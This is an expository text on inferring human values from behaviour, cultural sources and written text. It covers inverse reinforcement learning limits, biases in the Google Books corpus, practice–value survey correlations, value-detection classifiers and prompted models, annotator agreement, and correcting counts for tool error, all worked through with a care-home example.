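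Few people want anything like that. Skalse and Abate accept that a narrower set of candidate reward functions might avoid the problem, if it still includes the true one. Weighting a short list of named values narrows the set this way, but if the list leaves out something a person values, the true reward function is outside the set. Their results are also about what a method can guarantee, so they don't show how large the errors usually are.

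*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work showing that mistakes about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic. A program would make this mistake if it treated a resident's open door as her own choice on the ten nights when staff fixed it open.

More recent work drops the assumption that people already know how to get what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who chooses badly at first and improves with experience, such as a new resident who has yet to learn when the corridor lights go off. They prove that some methods can recover what she wants under certain assumptions about how she learns, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. The observer still has to assume something about how she improves.

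### A test with known values

Nobody can check an estimate of a person's values against the true ones. Starace and Soule (2025) avoided this problem in *Behavioral Inference at Scale* by studying invented characters and assigning the values themselves. They instructed Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, to play 36 characters in a text-based dungeon game. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine belief systems from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, which combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic.

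The characters faced moral dilemmas, such as an officer who offered them corrupt power. They also found objects that tested their motivation, such as a heavy golden idol that appeals to a treasure hunter but slows down anyone in a hurry. Starace and Soule trained neural networks on the records of about 7,200 games, labelled with the correct answers, and tested them on about 1,560 others.

The networks identified the motivation in 98–100% of cases but the belief system in at most 34.0%, compared with 11% by guessing. More evidence helped an earlier type of network only slightly, from 19.2% to 23.0%, when the researchers raised the share of squares containing a test of the character's values from 30% to 81% and added the questions characters asked.

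Starace and Soule attribute the gap to the many reasons that can lead to one act. A character who wants wealth keeps picking up treasure, but one who helps a stranger may do so out of duty or compassion, because a rule requires it, or to keep good and evil in balance. Harmful acts have fewer possible explanations, and the networks correctly identified evil characters more often than good ones (43.0% against 30.5%). The networks' most common wrong prediction was "true neutral", the middle of the nine categories, and only 23% of their "true neutral" predictions were correct.

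The 34% may not apply to people. The "true" values were only instructions to a model playing a character, and the model sometimes ignored them. In one game, a chaotic evil character was invited to abuse prisoners but reported the abuse to the authorities, yet it scored 0.9 out of 1 for staying in character. Starace and Soule suspect that the model's safety training made it behave well. Some of the networks' mistakes may therefore have arisen because the model didn't act on the values it was given.

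The near-perfect result for motivations also makes them look easier to identify than they are in real life, because each character had a single motivation and the game offered constant opportunities to act on it. A care-home resident, by contrast, may want rest, company and safety on the same evening.

The results didn't carry over well to other language models. When three others played the characters, the same networks identified the belief system in 11–22% of cases and the motivation in 59–64%. Starace and Soule also can't tell whether the behaviour lacked the missing information or their networks failed to find it. Still, the experiment is a concrete case where an observer could work out what someone was pursuing but know very little about why.

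### Watching what one does not endorse

Video and social media platforms don't know when their users are acting irrationally. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a platform that aims to benefit its users but knows only how much they use it. Each user in the model has both impulsive and considered preferences. The impulsive preferences often determine whether the user carries on in the moment, while the considered ones reflect whether the time is well spent. Such users can have long sessions that do them little good. Changes to the platform can also raise usage steadily until people suddenly quit.

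A simplified example with invented numbers shows how both can happen. A woman opens an app to watch one clip, which on reflection she values at 5. She values each further clip at −1, because she would rather be asleep, but after each clip there is some chance that she keeps watching on impulse.

| Chance of watching another clip | Average clips per session | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
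| 80% | 5 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | −4 |

A platform that counted clips would see the move from 50% to 80% as a success, even though she has lost most of the benefit. At 90% she would be better off without the app, and she will delete it if she realises this. Until then, her record looks the same as that of someone who enjoys the clips more and more.

In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's account, some changes to a platform keep people watching because the content is more worthwhile, and others because it is harder to stop, so more use isn't always bad. To tell these changes apart, the platform has to make the normative assumption that people's considered preferences are the ones that count. That assumption is plausible for a woman who deletes the app at two in the morning, but less so for one who says she ought to watch fewer soap operas because her daughter disapproves of them.

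### Signs that the model is wrong

A model that reverses both the wants and the planner makes the same predictions as the true model, so no check against the record can reveal the error. Results from Shah and colleagues also show that accurate predictions are not enough to validate the wants. But several more ordinary mistakes do leave signs that an analyst can look for.

Errors that form a pattern are a sign that the model is incomplete. If a resident's surprising choices all fall on Sunday evenings, after her son has visited, they are probably not random, and the model is missing something about those evenings. A more flexible formula for random error would improve the model's fit, but it would also make the analyst less likely to notice the pattern.

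People also limit their own options, even when doing so takes effort. If a woman's choices simply reflected her wants, an extra option that she could ignore would do her no harm. A model without temptation therefore can't easily explain why she takes a longer route to avoid a doughnut shop, or asks the night nurse to keep the biscuits at the desk.

The analyst can also vary everything she had to guess, such as the discount rate or which nights the resident had a free choice, and repeat the calculation. If privacy ranks above rest under one reasonable guess and below it under another, the ranking comes from the guess. Different starting points are worth trying too, because a program may find several sets of weights that fit equally well.

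When someone's priorities seem to shift during her first weeks in a new place, she may still be learning how it works. If a resident closes her door in March and leaves it open in May, she may care about privacy as much as before but have learned that the carers knock.

An analyst should be suspicious if software gives nearly everyone the same answer. When Starace and Soule tested their network on games played by a larger Llama model, it classified 99% of the games as lawful good, although the characters came from all nine categories.

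## Choosing books, films and records, and judging whom they speak for

A door log can't show whether a resident closes her door because she wants privacy or out of a habit she learned as a child. A novel or film from the town where she grew up may show what people there thought of closed bedroom doors, but its author or director may have had little in common with her.

### What a source is evidence of

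Masuda, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Culture and the Mind*, define cultural products as tangible, public, shared representations that convey a culture's dominant values. They include religious texts, films, song lyrics and advertisements. Under this definition, the values in a work are dominant from the outset, but an analyst needs to find out whether they are, and among whom. The definition also leaves out private records such as diaries and ledgers. It is safer to start by asking what each source could be evidence of.

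Some sources record what people did. A register of births lists the names parents chose, and *Are common names becoming less common?* uses baby names in Japan as evidence of growing individualism. The register doesn't record why parents chose those names, but the clerk who compiled it wasn't trying to persuade anyone.

Other sources show how people thought one should behave. An etiquette book that tells guests to knock before entering a bedroom is evidence of a standard, or at least of its author's standard. It also suggests that some guests didn't knock, or the advice would have been unnecessary.

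A popular pirate story shows what its readers enjoyed imagining, but few of them would have wanted to live among pirates, and depicting a robbery isn't the same as endorsing it. A wartime government film about cheerful, united factory workers shows what officials wanted the public to believe, which may differ from how the workers felt.

### Seven filters

Suppose a mill worker in 1950 had firm views about bedroom doors. A researcher can find those views today only if somebody wrote them down, and the worker was probably too tired after a long shift to do it herself. If a novelist wrote about her instead, the views in the book are partly the novelist's.

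A publisher then has to pay for the book. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds point out in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* (2015) that authors, editors and publishers try to anticipate or dictate what people will read, and that nobody can predict success reliably. Films cost more to make than books, so fewer people decide which ones get made.

From 1934, Hollywood studios enforced a censorship code, the Production Code, that did not allow films to side with criminals. The punishment of gangsters in those films reflects the Code as much as the audience's sense of justice.

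Sales affect which books publishers reprint, and so how many copies there are to preserve. Even popular works can disappear. Most American silent films no longer exist, partly because studios saw no further use for them.

Translation can bring outsiders into a collection as well as leave out people it should represent. Pechenick and colleagues found two foreign characters among the names that distinguish English fiction of the 1940s from that of the 1930s. One came from a Russian novel and the other from a German one, both published in English translation during the decade. Digitisation is the last filter, because software has to be able to read the scanned page.

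Small advantages compound across the seven filters. If two groups start with the same number of stories to tell, but one group's works are 25% more likely to pass each filter, that group's works end up nearly five times as common (1.25⁷ ≈ 4.8).

### How Google Books changed underneath its users

Google digitised some 15 million books, mostly from university libraries. In 2009 it released word counts for about 5 million of them, chosen for their good scans and reliable details such as publication dates. *Exploring the Possibility of Peak Individualism, Humanity's Existential Crisis* puts these at about 4% of all books ever published. A second version in 2012 covered 8 million. Researchers have used the counts to study changes in individualism, gender and city life, usually assuming that the mix of books stayed much the same.

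Pechenick and colleagues tested that assumption by finding which words differed most between decades. If a word has frequency *p* in one decade and *q* in another, with an average of *m*, it contributes

−*m* log₂ *m* + ½(*p* log₂ *p* + *q* log₂ *q*)

to the total difference, a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A word whose frequency stays the same contributes nothing. New words count heavily. One that goes from zero to 1 per million contributes more than one that rises from 1 to 3 per million (0.50 against 0.38, in millionths of a bit).

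Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the opening and closing parentheses contributed most to the change in word counts in the general English collection. Mentions of years made up 19 of the 30 largest contributions, and words such as "data", "percent" and "model" also became more common. These are signs of academic writing, with its citations and figures. The scientific share of the collection had grown, so the counts could change even if what ordinary readers read or cared about did not.

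Even the 2009 collection labelled as fiction contained a lot of medical writing, and "patients" was among the words that rose most. Only the 2012 fiction collection largely avoided the problem.

This undermines at least one conclusion about culture. Earlier researchers had noticed that mentions of later years faded faster than mentions of earlier ones, and inferred that society was forgetting its past more quickly. Pechenick and colleagues attribute the pattern to scientists' citation habits. Mentions of each new year peak higher than the last in the general collection, but not in the 2012 fiction collection.

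A separate problem is that the collection includes each book only once, apart from reprints and new editions, however many people read it. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and in the 2012 fiction collection "Lanny" appears more often than "Hitler" for most of the war. Sinclair's novels produced that result, and it would be the same if hardly anyone had read them. "Frodo" mostly declines after the mid-1950s, because people who reread *The Lord of the Rings* add nothing to the count.

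To guard against these distortions, *The rise and fall of rationality in language* checks whether its trends also appear in fiction and the *New York Times*, and finds that they do. A change in the mix of genres is therefore a less likely explanation, although editors selected both the novels and the newspaper articles.

Another safeguard is to use a collection with the same balance of genres in every decade, such as the 400-million-word Corpus of Historical American English. *Diachronic semantic change in language is constrained by how people use and learn language*, which used both collections, notes that a fixed balance would hide the change if readers really did abandon one genre for another.

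The choice of search words can also favour one period. For *Increases in Individualistic Words and Phrases in American Books*, Twenge, Campbell and Gentile (2012) counted words that present-day participants had suggested and rated. The individualistic words became more common between 1960 and 2008, but so did the communal ones, probably because both lists reflected current speech. The researchers concluded that the true rise in individualism was likely significantly smaller than in their simplest figures.

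### Comparing works with surveys

Psychologists comparing works and surveys have most often looked at individualism, which puts the person before the group, and collectivism, which puts the group first. A 2008 meta-analysis by Beth Morling and Marika Lamoreaux pooled the results of earlier studies of cultural products. *Are societies becoming more self-centric?* (Golubickis, Jalalian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the meta-analysis found Western works to be more individualistic and less collectivistic than comparable works from Asia.

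Surveys show a similar pattern. Language Log's *How to turn Americans into Asians (or vice versa)* describes a meta-analysis in which Americans were, on average, more individualistic and less collectivistic than East Asians. The effect sizes (the gap between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups) were moderate to large.

The survey results are a less reliable standard of comparison than this suggests. Language Log also describes 67 experiments in which a brief task, such as circling "I" or "we" in a text, shifted people's answers. The median effect size was about 0.47, similar to the differences between regions. If two groups' scores follow bell curves that differ by that much, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other only 63% of the time.

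The agreement is also about the direction of a contrast that researchers already expected to find. It gives some support to inferring broad cultural differences from works, but much less to inferring how people in a town felt about bedroom doors from its novels.

*Culture and Business* describes a study that examined both advertisements and their audiences. American advertisements tended to stress personal success, and Korean ones family and harmony. Participants in each country found the style common in their own country more persuasive. The advertisers seem to have understood their customers, though what persuades people to buy something may not be what they value most.

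Golubickis and colleagues avoided the Lanny Budd problem by choosing songs for their popularity. They took the ten most popular songs of each year from 1970 to 2019 in the United States, Germany, Japan and Hong Kong, and measured how often the lyrics used words like "I" and "me". These words became more frequent in the United States and Germany but not in Japan or Hong Kong.

Choosing works by popularity has its own problems. The German charts included songs in English, French, Italian and Spanish, so they reflect German listeners' tastes but not always the work of German songwriters. No single Hong Kong chart covered the whole period, so the researchers had to combine several, including lists of award winners. The differences between Japan and the two Western countries fell just short of statistical significance.

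The choice of years also matters. An earlier study of American hits from 1980 to 2007 found that "we" and "us" had become less common, but Golubickis and colleagues found no decline over the 50 years they studied. Another study found that American hits used "I" more when unemployment was low and "we" more when it was high. A collection drawn mainly from boom years could therefore make a country look more self-centred than it usually is.

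### Praising what one has or what one lacks

Hard times may bring people together, so that the songs about "we" describe their lives. Or people may miss the support of others and enjoy hearing about it. A survey of managers suggests that the second explanation deserves more attention than it usually gets.

The GLOBE Project asked over 17,000 middle managers in 62 cultures how things were in their society, and how they should be, on nine dimensions of culture. For example, it asked whether people in power try to increase their social distance from the less powerful, and whether they should. If societies live by their values, the two sets of answers should be positively correlated.

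Across societies, values and practices were negatively correlated on seven of the nine dimensions (Maseland and van Hoorn, 2009, *Explaining the negative correlation between values and practices*). These correlations ranged from −0.26 for assertiveness to −0.62 for uncertainty avoidance, which concerns rules and predictability. Only equality between the sexes had a significant positive correlation (0.32).

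Maseland and van Hoorn explain this with diminishing marginal utility: the more we have of something, the less we value a little more of it. People short of bread want the government to provide more, and once it provides plenty, the same people want it to provide less, even though their general liking for bread hasn't changed.

The same could happen in the care home. Suppose a resident gives privacy a weight of 2 and company a weight of 1, and that one more hour of either is worth its weight divided by the hours of it she already has. With eight hours of privacy and two of company, another hour of privacy is worth 0.25 and another hour of company 0.5. She will ask for company, and an observer who records only the request will wrongly conclude that she gives company more weight than privacy.

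Maseland and van Hoorn allow that surveys probably capture both values and current shortages, in unknown proportions. Their earlier claim that any information about values in such answers is accidental is too strong. They suggest asking people to choose between whole imagined societies, such as a very free but very unequal one and a less free but more equal one, but researchers can't ask this of the original readers of a novel from 1920.

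Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2010), in *Negative practice–value correlations in the GLOBE data*, find the explanation credible but list several others. The questionnaire asked about practices first, so people may have answered the later questions about values by comparison. A discontented minority may give extreme answers to both sets of questions, widening the gap between the national averages for practices and values. Managers in some countries may also be more comfortable criticising how things are than managers elsewhere.

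The correlation can also mislead. In one example from Taras and colleagues, half the countries score 9 out of 10 for a practice and 8 for the matching value, while the other half score 8 and 9. Every country scores high on both, yet the correlation is −1. Taras and colleagues leave the question open, but they note that values and practices are positively correlated when researchers compare individuals instead of countries.

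So neither rule is reliable for books and films. Tales full of generous hosts may come from a hospitable village or from one where travellers often went hungry. Records of what people there did, such as an inn's accounts or a parish's payments to the poor, can help us tell which. If praise for hospitality in the stories faded as hospitality became more common, scarcity would better explain the praise. If the praise continued, the stories may describe something people both had and cared about.

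### Reweighting a lopsided collection

Some distortions are easy to correct, such as having too many works from one group. Suppose a value appears in 60% of works from group A and 20% of works from group B. If a collection has 80 works from A and 20 from B, the value appears in 48 + 4 = 52% of them. If the two groups are equally large in the population, weighting them equally gives ½ × 60% + ½ × 20% = 40%.

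An analyst corrects the 52% to 40% by counting each work from A as 0.625 of a work (50/80) and each work from B as 2.5 works (50/20). The result then depends heavily on the few works from B, because misreading one of them shifts the total by 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 for a work from A.

The 40% is still a share of works, and the share of people who hold the value may be quite different. Weighting by population is also a choice. An analyst who wants to know what people read would weight by readers instead, so a best-seller would count far more than a book that few people bought.

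Weighting also requires knowing who made each work. The public Google Books counts omit this information because of copyright, so nobody can reweight them by author. Pechenick and colleagues say the lack of author information also makes the counts of little use for studying censorship.

Weights also cannot correct for selection within a group. If publishers from group A chose all 20 of B's books, those books may reflect what A liked to read about B. Counting each one two and a half times makes that bias larger.

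The hardest case is a group that left no works. Suppose A and B each make up 35% of the population, and a third group, C, makes up the remaining 30%. A and B together contribute 21 + 7 = 28 percentage points. C could contribute anything from 0 to 30, so the true figure lies between 28% and 58%, and weighting cannot narrow that range because there are no works from C to weight. Leaving C out and reporting 40% assumes that its members resemble the average of the other two groups. A language model trained on the same collection would have the same gap. *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies* acknowledges that print culture may not always represent culture as a whole, and the people it represents worst are often those who left no works.

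### A record for each source

The care home can keep a short record of where each source came from and whom it might represent. Here are the entries for two invented sources, a novel set in a boarding house and a nightly log kept by nurses at the old local hospital.

| Question | Novel, 1956 | Night book, 1952–1960 |
|---|---|---|
| What is it evidence of? | What readers enjoyed imagining, and how the author saw boarding houses | What staff did at night |
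| Who made it, and who paid? | A local teacher; a London publisher | Night nurses; the hospital |
| What might they have left out? | Bedroom scenes, which the publisher cut | Mistakes, because the matron read it every morning |
| Who read it? | It sold well nationally; local sales unknown | The matron and the day staff |
| How did it survive? | A university library scanned a reprint | The county archive kept it, but two years are missing |
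| Whom might it speak for? | People who lived in rented rooms in the town | The hospital's staff |
| Who is missing? | Mill workers' own accounts; families who spoke Polish at home | Patients, whose wishes the nurses rarely noted |
| How can the home use it? | To suggest questions about locks and knocking | To check whether residents who were patients there got used to open doors |

Three of the residents grew up in those Polish-speaking families, and the home has found no book, film or record from their community. The home should write "none found" in their entry, so that nobody later assumes the novel covers them. It can also ask the three residents whether they have letters or photographs, and what their parents used to say about closed doors.

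## Detecting values in written text

Software can go through eight years of the old hospital's night book in minutes and mark the sentences that seem to express a value. Nobody at the care home has time to do this by hand. The software may use a word list, a classifier trained on sentences that people have labelled, or a language model that follows written instructions.

A sentence can express a value without naming it. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) gives the example "We should be happy and satisfied with what we have," from the guidelines for the people who labelled a large collection of news articles and political manifestos by hand. Under these guidelines, the sentence expresses humility because it urges people to be content with their situation, but it doesn't name humility or any other value.

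### Counting words

A word list assigns words to values. Software then counts how many of a text's words are listed under each value and usually divides by the length of the text. None of the sample sentence's ten words is an obvious candidate for the humility list, so its humility score is probably 0. If the list put "happy" under hedonism, the sentence would score 1/10 for hedonism, although its message is that people should want less.

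The best-known word list is the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which sorts words under the five foundations of Moral Foundations Theory. The Personal Values Dictionary (Ponizovskiy and colleagues, 2020) does the same for Schwartz's basic values. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of the Moral Foundations Dictionary. The original has nearly 600 words and its successor has over 2,000. The extended version has about 3,200 and gives each word a weight between 0 and 1 for each foundation.

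Only 281 words appear in both the original dictionary and its successor, less than half of the original's words. Almost 90% of the words in the extended dictionary appear in neither of the other two. Two researchers could therefore count the same foundation in the same letters and get different results because they chose different dictionaries.

Some entries also reflect their compilers' assumptions. The second version lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care, so a plain account of a family dinner scores for both. It also includes "deify" but not "deified". The software ignores context, so a single "refuse" led it to mark a 140-word post as being about authority.

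An advantage of word lists is that anyone can see which word produced a score. If the night book scores highly for care, the home can check within a minute whether the score came from "care" in "intensive care".

### Learning from labelled sentences

A classifier learns from examples which sentences express which values. Yeste and Rosso used DeBERTa, a language model of moderate size that turns a sentence into 768 numbers representing its meaning in context. A final layer converts these numbers into a probability for each of the 19 values in Schwartz's refined list. Training adjusts the model to raise the probabilities of the values the annotators chose and lower the rest. After training, the classifier marks every value whose probability exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5.

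A classifier can learn that "satisfied with what we have" means something different from "satisfied customers", but only if it is trained on enough similar sentences. Of the 44,758 sentences Yeste and Rosso used for training, 107 expressed humility. The classifier would likely give humility a low probability for the sample sentence and not mark the sentence as expressing it.

Training a classifier on several kinds of text helps it work on new kinds. Nguyen and colleagues trained theirs, Mformer, on 87,135 tweets, Reddit comments and sentences from news articles. They measured how well it ranked texts that express a moral foundation above texts that don't. It beat existing methods by 4–12% on the kinds of text it was trained on and by up to 17% on four other collections.

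### Giving a language model instructions

A researcher can prompt a language model to identify values without training it on labelled sentences. The researcher gives it a list of values, perhaps with definitions, and asks which ones a sentence expresses. Yeste and Rosso's prompt defines humility as "recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things". The sample sentence is about contentment, so a model that followed this definition closely could reasonably leave humility out. It might instead choose hedonism, which the prompt defines as pleasure and sensuous gratification. That answer would count as an error, partly because the annotators had fuller instructions than the model.

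The wording of the prompt can greatly affect a model's score. Yeste and Rosso tested four versions of a prompt on each of four models, and one model's score ranged from 0.087 to 0.177. Adding definitions gave the best result for three of the four models.

### From ValueEval to the 2026 results

The ValueEval competitions made these methods comparable by giving every team the same texts and labels. In 2023, teams had to identify the values behind short arguments, each with a premise, a conclusion and a stance. In 2024, the texts were single sentences from news articles and manifestos in nine languages, also provided in machine-translated English. The best English entry, from a team that included Yeste and Rosso, scored about 0.28.

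That score is an F1, which combines precision (*P*, the share of marked sentences that are marked correctly) with recall (*R*, the share of true cases that the tool finds). F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only when both precision and recall are high. The competition averaged F1 over the 19 values, so humility counted as much as values that are forty times more common.

Yeste and Rosso tested ways to raise the score on the 2024 collection of 74,231 sentences. A standard classifier with the usual threshold of 0.5 matched the best competition entry, at 0.282. Lowering the threshold to about 0.3 raised the score to 0.315 without retraining, because a classifier usually gives a rare value a probability below 0.5 even when the value is present. Adding features such as word lists, topics or the two previous sentences improved the score by at most 0.005 on average, which could be chance. Averaging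 the probabilities from three classifiers gave the best score, 0.332.

The best single prompted model reached only 0.238. But all the prompted models were small enough to fit on an inexpensive graphics card, so we can't infer from this how today's largest models would do.

The average conceals large differences between values:

| Value | Share of test sentences | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature | 2.0% | 0.578 |
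| Tradition | 1.4% | 0.466 |
| Self-direction: action | 3.5% | 0.218 |
| Conformity: interpersonal (not upsetting people) | 1.3% | 0.151 |
| Humility | 0.2% | 0.021 |

Common values are generally easier to detect, but vocabulary matters too. Writers who care about nature use words like "climate" and "conservation", and writers who care about tradition mention religion and heritage. People who want to decide things for themselves can say so in many different ways. Yeste and Rosso suggest that more labelled examples would probably help with humility, but less with self-direction in action, which already had 1,616. This is a problem for the care home, because self-direction in action is the value on Schwartz's list closest to a resident's autonomy.

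Detecting only whether a sentence expresses any value gets a much higher F1, 0.73, but a program that marked every sentence would score 0.67, because about half of the sentences express a value.

Detecting values is still difficult when they are merged into broader groups. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) merged the 19 values into eight overlapping groups and examined them as four opposing pairs. The easiest pair to detect, growth and self-protection, scored 0.58. The hardest, openness to change and conservation, scored 0.42, with 0.50 for conservation and 0.34 for openness. Sentences about conservation were more than twice as common as those about openness, and rules and order may be easier to recognise than a taste for novelty.

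Using these groups as a filter, with the program considering a specific value only if it had detected the value's group, didn't reliably help. A filter can remove false alarms, but later steps can't recover the true cases it misses. According to the study, a better threshold also raised the score for social and personal focus from 0.41 to 0.57. But in the results table, the original classifier scored 0.43 when only the threshold changed, and the versions that scored 0.57 also had extra features.

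Neither study separates sentences in which a value is fulfilled from those in which it is frustrated, although the annotators recorded the difference. A report of safe streets and a report of a burglary can both count as security. A label therefore shows that a sentence concerns a value, but not that the writer holds it.

### Moral words and moral demands

A writer can mention a value without using it to argue for anything. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) studies passages in which people invoke a moral value to support a demand. In one of its examples, a writer complains that the mayor says nothing about child poverty while promoting prestige projects, and wants politicians held accountable. Another example mentions child poverty without demanding anything, describing researchers who collect data on how politicians respond to it.

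The German part of the collection, the only part fully annotated so far, contains 11,503 passages from seven genres, including parliamentary debates, letters to the editor and Wikipedia discussions. The team found them by searching for about 3,000 words that can indicate morality. The collection is therefore a good test of whether a tool can tell moral arguments from neutral mentions, but a poor test of whether it can detect values in sentences without any of those words, because the search would have missed such sentences.

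Becker and colleagues asked five language models to find the words in each passage that express a moral value and to name the moral foundation. Under the strict standard, a model had to mark exactly the same words as the annotators and choose the same foundation. No model scored above 0.20 with any prompt. Giving credit for partial overlap raised the best score only to 0.22.

These scores understate how well the models interpreted the passages. Two team members rated the demands that the models had extracted or reconstructed at an average of 4.27 out of 5. A model can evidently identify what a writer wants even when it selects different words than the annotators did as expressing the value. Stronger models are also now available. The strict score is still the relevant one for a project that needs to know exactly which phrase expresses which value.

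The models' most frequent false alarms included neutral uses of words such as "duty" and "responsibility", some of them in quotations. In most of the cases they missed, the models failed to detect a demand, often because the writer only implied it. In a test on 150 passages, the models marked 59% as moralising on average, while the human experts marked 38% and the student assistants 23–24%.

### When annotators disagree

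The finished collection classifies 73 of those 150 passages (49%) as moralising, so even the experts marked fewer than the official labels would lead us to expect. The labels also depended on how thoroughly people had checked them. Moralising passages make up 45% of the test set, where three experts reviewed the passages first judged neutral, compared with 18% of the rest of the collection. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the extra checking.

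A simple percentage is a misleading measure of agreement when a value is rare, because two people who mark almost nothing will agree about almost everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect by chance, given how often each person marks a sentence, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two annotators. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, point out that kappa depends heavily on how common the positive cases are, so they also report PABAK, a version adjusted for this. For a yes-or-no question and two annotators, PABAK is 2*p*ₒ − 1, where *p*ₒ is the proportion of cases on which the annotators agree.

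In these invented cases, two annotators read 1,000 sentences and disagree about 50 of them, with each marking 25 that the other does not:

| | Both mark | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common value | 475 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rare value | 25 | 95% | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Rare value, no overlap | 0 | 95% | −0.03 | 0.90 |

Kappa is much lower for the rare value, even though the number of disagreements is the same. PABAK stays at 0.90 in the last row, where the annotators never mark the same sentence. For a rare value, it is safer to report kappa, PABAK and the number of sentences that both annotators marked.

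Becker and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of 0.71 on whether a passage was moralising, which is high for a subjective question. Agreement was much lower in *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025), where five computer science students labelled the values in 50 comments from the Dutch energy consultation used in the work on Axies. Fleiss' kappa was 0.0144 for values, hardly better than chance, and 0.514 for topic, so the students agreed moderately well about what a comment was about but not about what its writer valued. Their instructions encouraged disagreement by telling them to follow their own perspective.

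If such disagreement came only from careless mistakes, knowing how a student labelled other things would not help predict which values that student would choose. Dobrinoiu and colleagues tested this with a small language model. With no information about the student, the model's average F1 was 0.217. When they showed it how the student had labelled the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of the comment and of nine similar ones, the average rose to 0.35. The best result for any student was 0.444.

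The improvement suggests that some of the disagreement comes from stable differences between readers. But labels for a comment's emotion and topic also contain information about the comment itself, whoever supplied them. A stronger test would be to predict one student's values from another student's labels and see whether the improvement disappears. None of the 21 set-ups in the study did this. Even a predictable reader may be wrong, for example by always confusing humility with conformity.

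Repeating the task can help distinguish mistakes from differences in interpretation. If an annotator labels the same sentence differently a month later, the first label may have been a slip. If she changes her label after a colleague points out a "not" that she overlooked, the first label was certainly a mistake. When two people have read the sentence carefully and still disagree, their reasons matter more. Suppose the night book records that a patient "asked for the screen again". One reader infers a wish for privacy and another a wish for darkness. Neither has made a mistake, because the entry doesn't contain enough information to decide.

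The project can correct mistakes, but where annotators read a text differently, it should keep their labels separate and calculate results for each reading. Trager and colleagues warn that pressing annotators to agree can suppress real variation in moral judgement, but they chose their five main annotators partly for how well they agreed with others. The rule for combining labels also matters. Trager and colleagues counted a foundation as present if at least half of a comment's annotators had marked it, while Nguyen and colleagues, using comments from the same project, required only one annotator.

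### Correcting a count for the tool's errors

Suppose the care home wants to know how often the later volumes of the night book, from 1956 to 1960, mention a patient's wish for privacy. A tool marks 8% of the sentences as mentioning it. The home knows from earlier checks that the tool finds half of the sentences that do mention it and wrongly marks 5% of the others.

If *p* is the true share, the marked sentences consist of 0.5 × *p* true cases and 0.05 × (1 − *p*) false ones. Together they make up 8%, so

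0.5*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.08

which gives *p* = 0.03/0.45, or about 6.7%. The uncorrected figure of 8% looks close, but only because the missed cases and the false alarms nearly cancel out. In every 1,000 sentences, the tool marks about 33 true cases and 47 false ones, so 58% of the marked sentences are wrong. Anyone who picked out a few marked sentences to illustrate the patients' wish for privacy would probably choose some that have nothing to do with it.

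More generally, if *m* is the share the tool marks, *s* the share of true cases it finds and *f* the share of other sentences it wrongly flags, the corrected estimate is

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In this example, raising *f* by one percentage point lowers the estimate by about two. If the tool marked only 4% of sentences, the estimate would be negative, a clear sign that these error rates don't apply to the text.

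Error rates can easily change between periods or genres. In the volumes from 1952 to 1955, the nurses may have written "screens round bed 4" where their successors wrote "patient asked for privacy", so the tool would miss more true cases. The 1956 novel set in a boarding house is full of doors and keys, which could cause more false alarms. In the following table the true share is the same in all three texts, but the home applies the rates of 50% and 5% to each:

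| Text | True cases found | Others wrongly flagged | Marked | True share | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night book, 1956–60 | 50% | 5% | 8.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Night book, 1952–55 | 30% | 5% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| Novel | 50% | 7% | 9.9% | 6.7% | 10.8% |

Only the wording changed, but concern for privacy would appear to have almost doubled during the 1950s and to be even greater in the novel.

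Comparing F1 scores would not reliably reveal the problem, because F1 also depends on how common a value is. With the same error rates of 50% and 5%, the tool would score 0.25 on a text where 2% of sentences express the value and 0.59 on one where 20% do. Yeste and Rosso saw this effect when their classifier scored 0.254 on sentences originally in English and 0.320 on translated ones. The translated sentences scored higher because 54% of them expressed at least one value, compared with 28% of the original English ones. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared sets with similar numbers of values per sentence.

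Becker and colleagues found no effect of genre in their collection, but they looked only at passages on which at least 80% of the humans and 80% of the models agreed. That leaves out the difficult passages, where differences in error rates would be most likely to appear.

A better test is to have people read a sample from each text. For the later night books, the home could draw 200 marked and 800 unmarked sentences at random and ask two people to label them without seeing the tool's marks. With the rates above, they should find about 83 true cases among the marked sentences and 29 among the unmarked ones. The two groups have to count in proportion to their size in the book:

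8% × 83/200 + 92% × 29/800 ≈ 3.3% + 3.3% ≈ 6.7%

Half of this total comes from the marked sentences, which confirms that the tool finds half of the true cases. The other 117 marked sentences are false alarms, which puts the false alarm rate at about 5%. The home can then repeat the exercise for the earlier volumes and the novel. Samples of this size would probably reveal both changes, because the drop from 50% to 30% would be about three times the usual chance variation, and the rise from 5% to 7% about four times.

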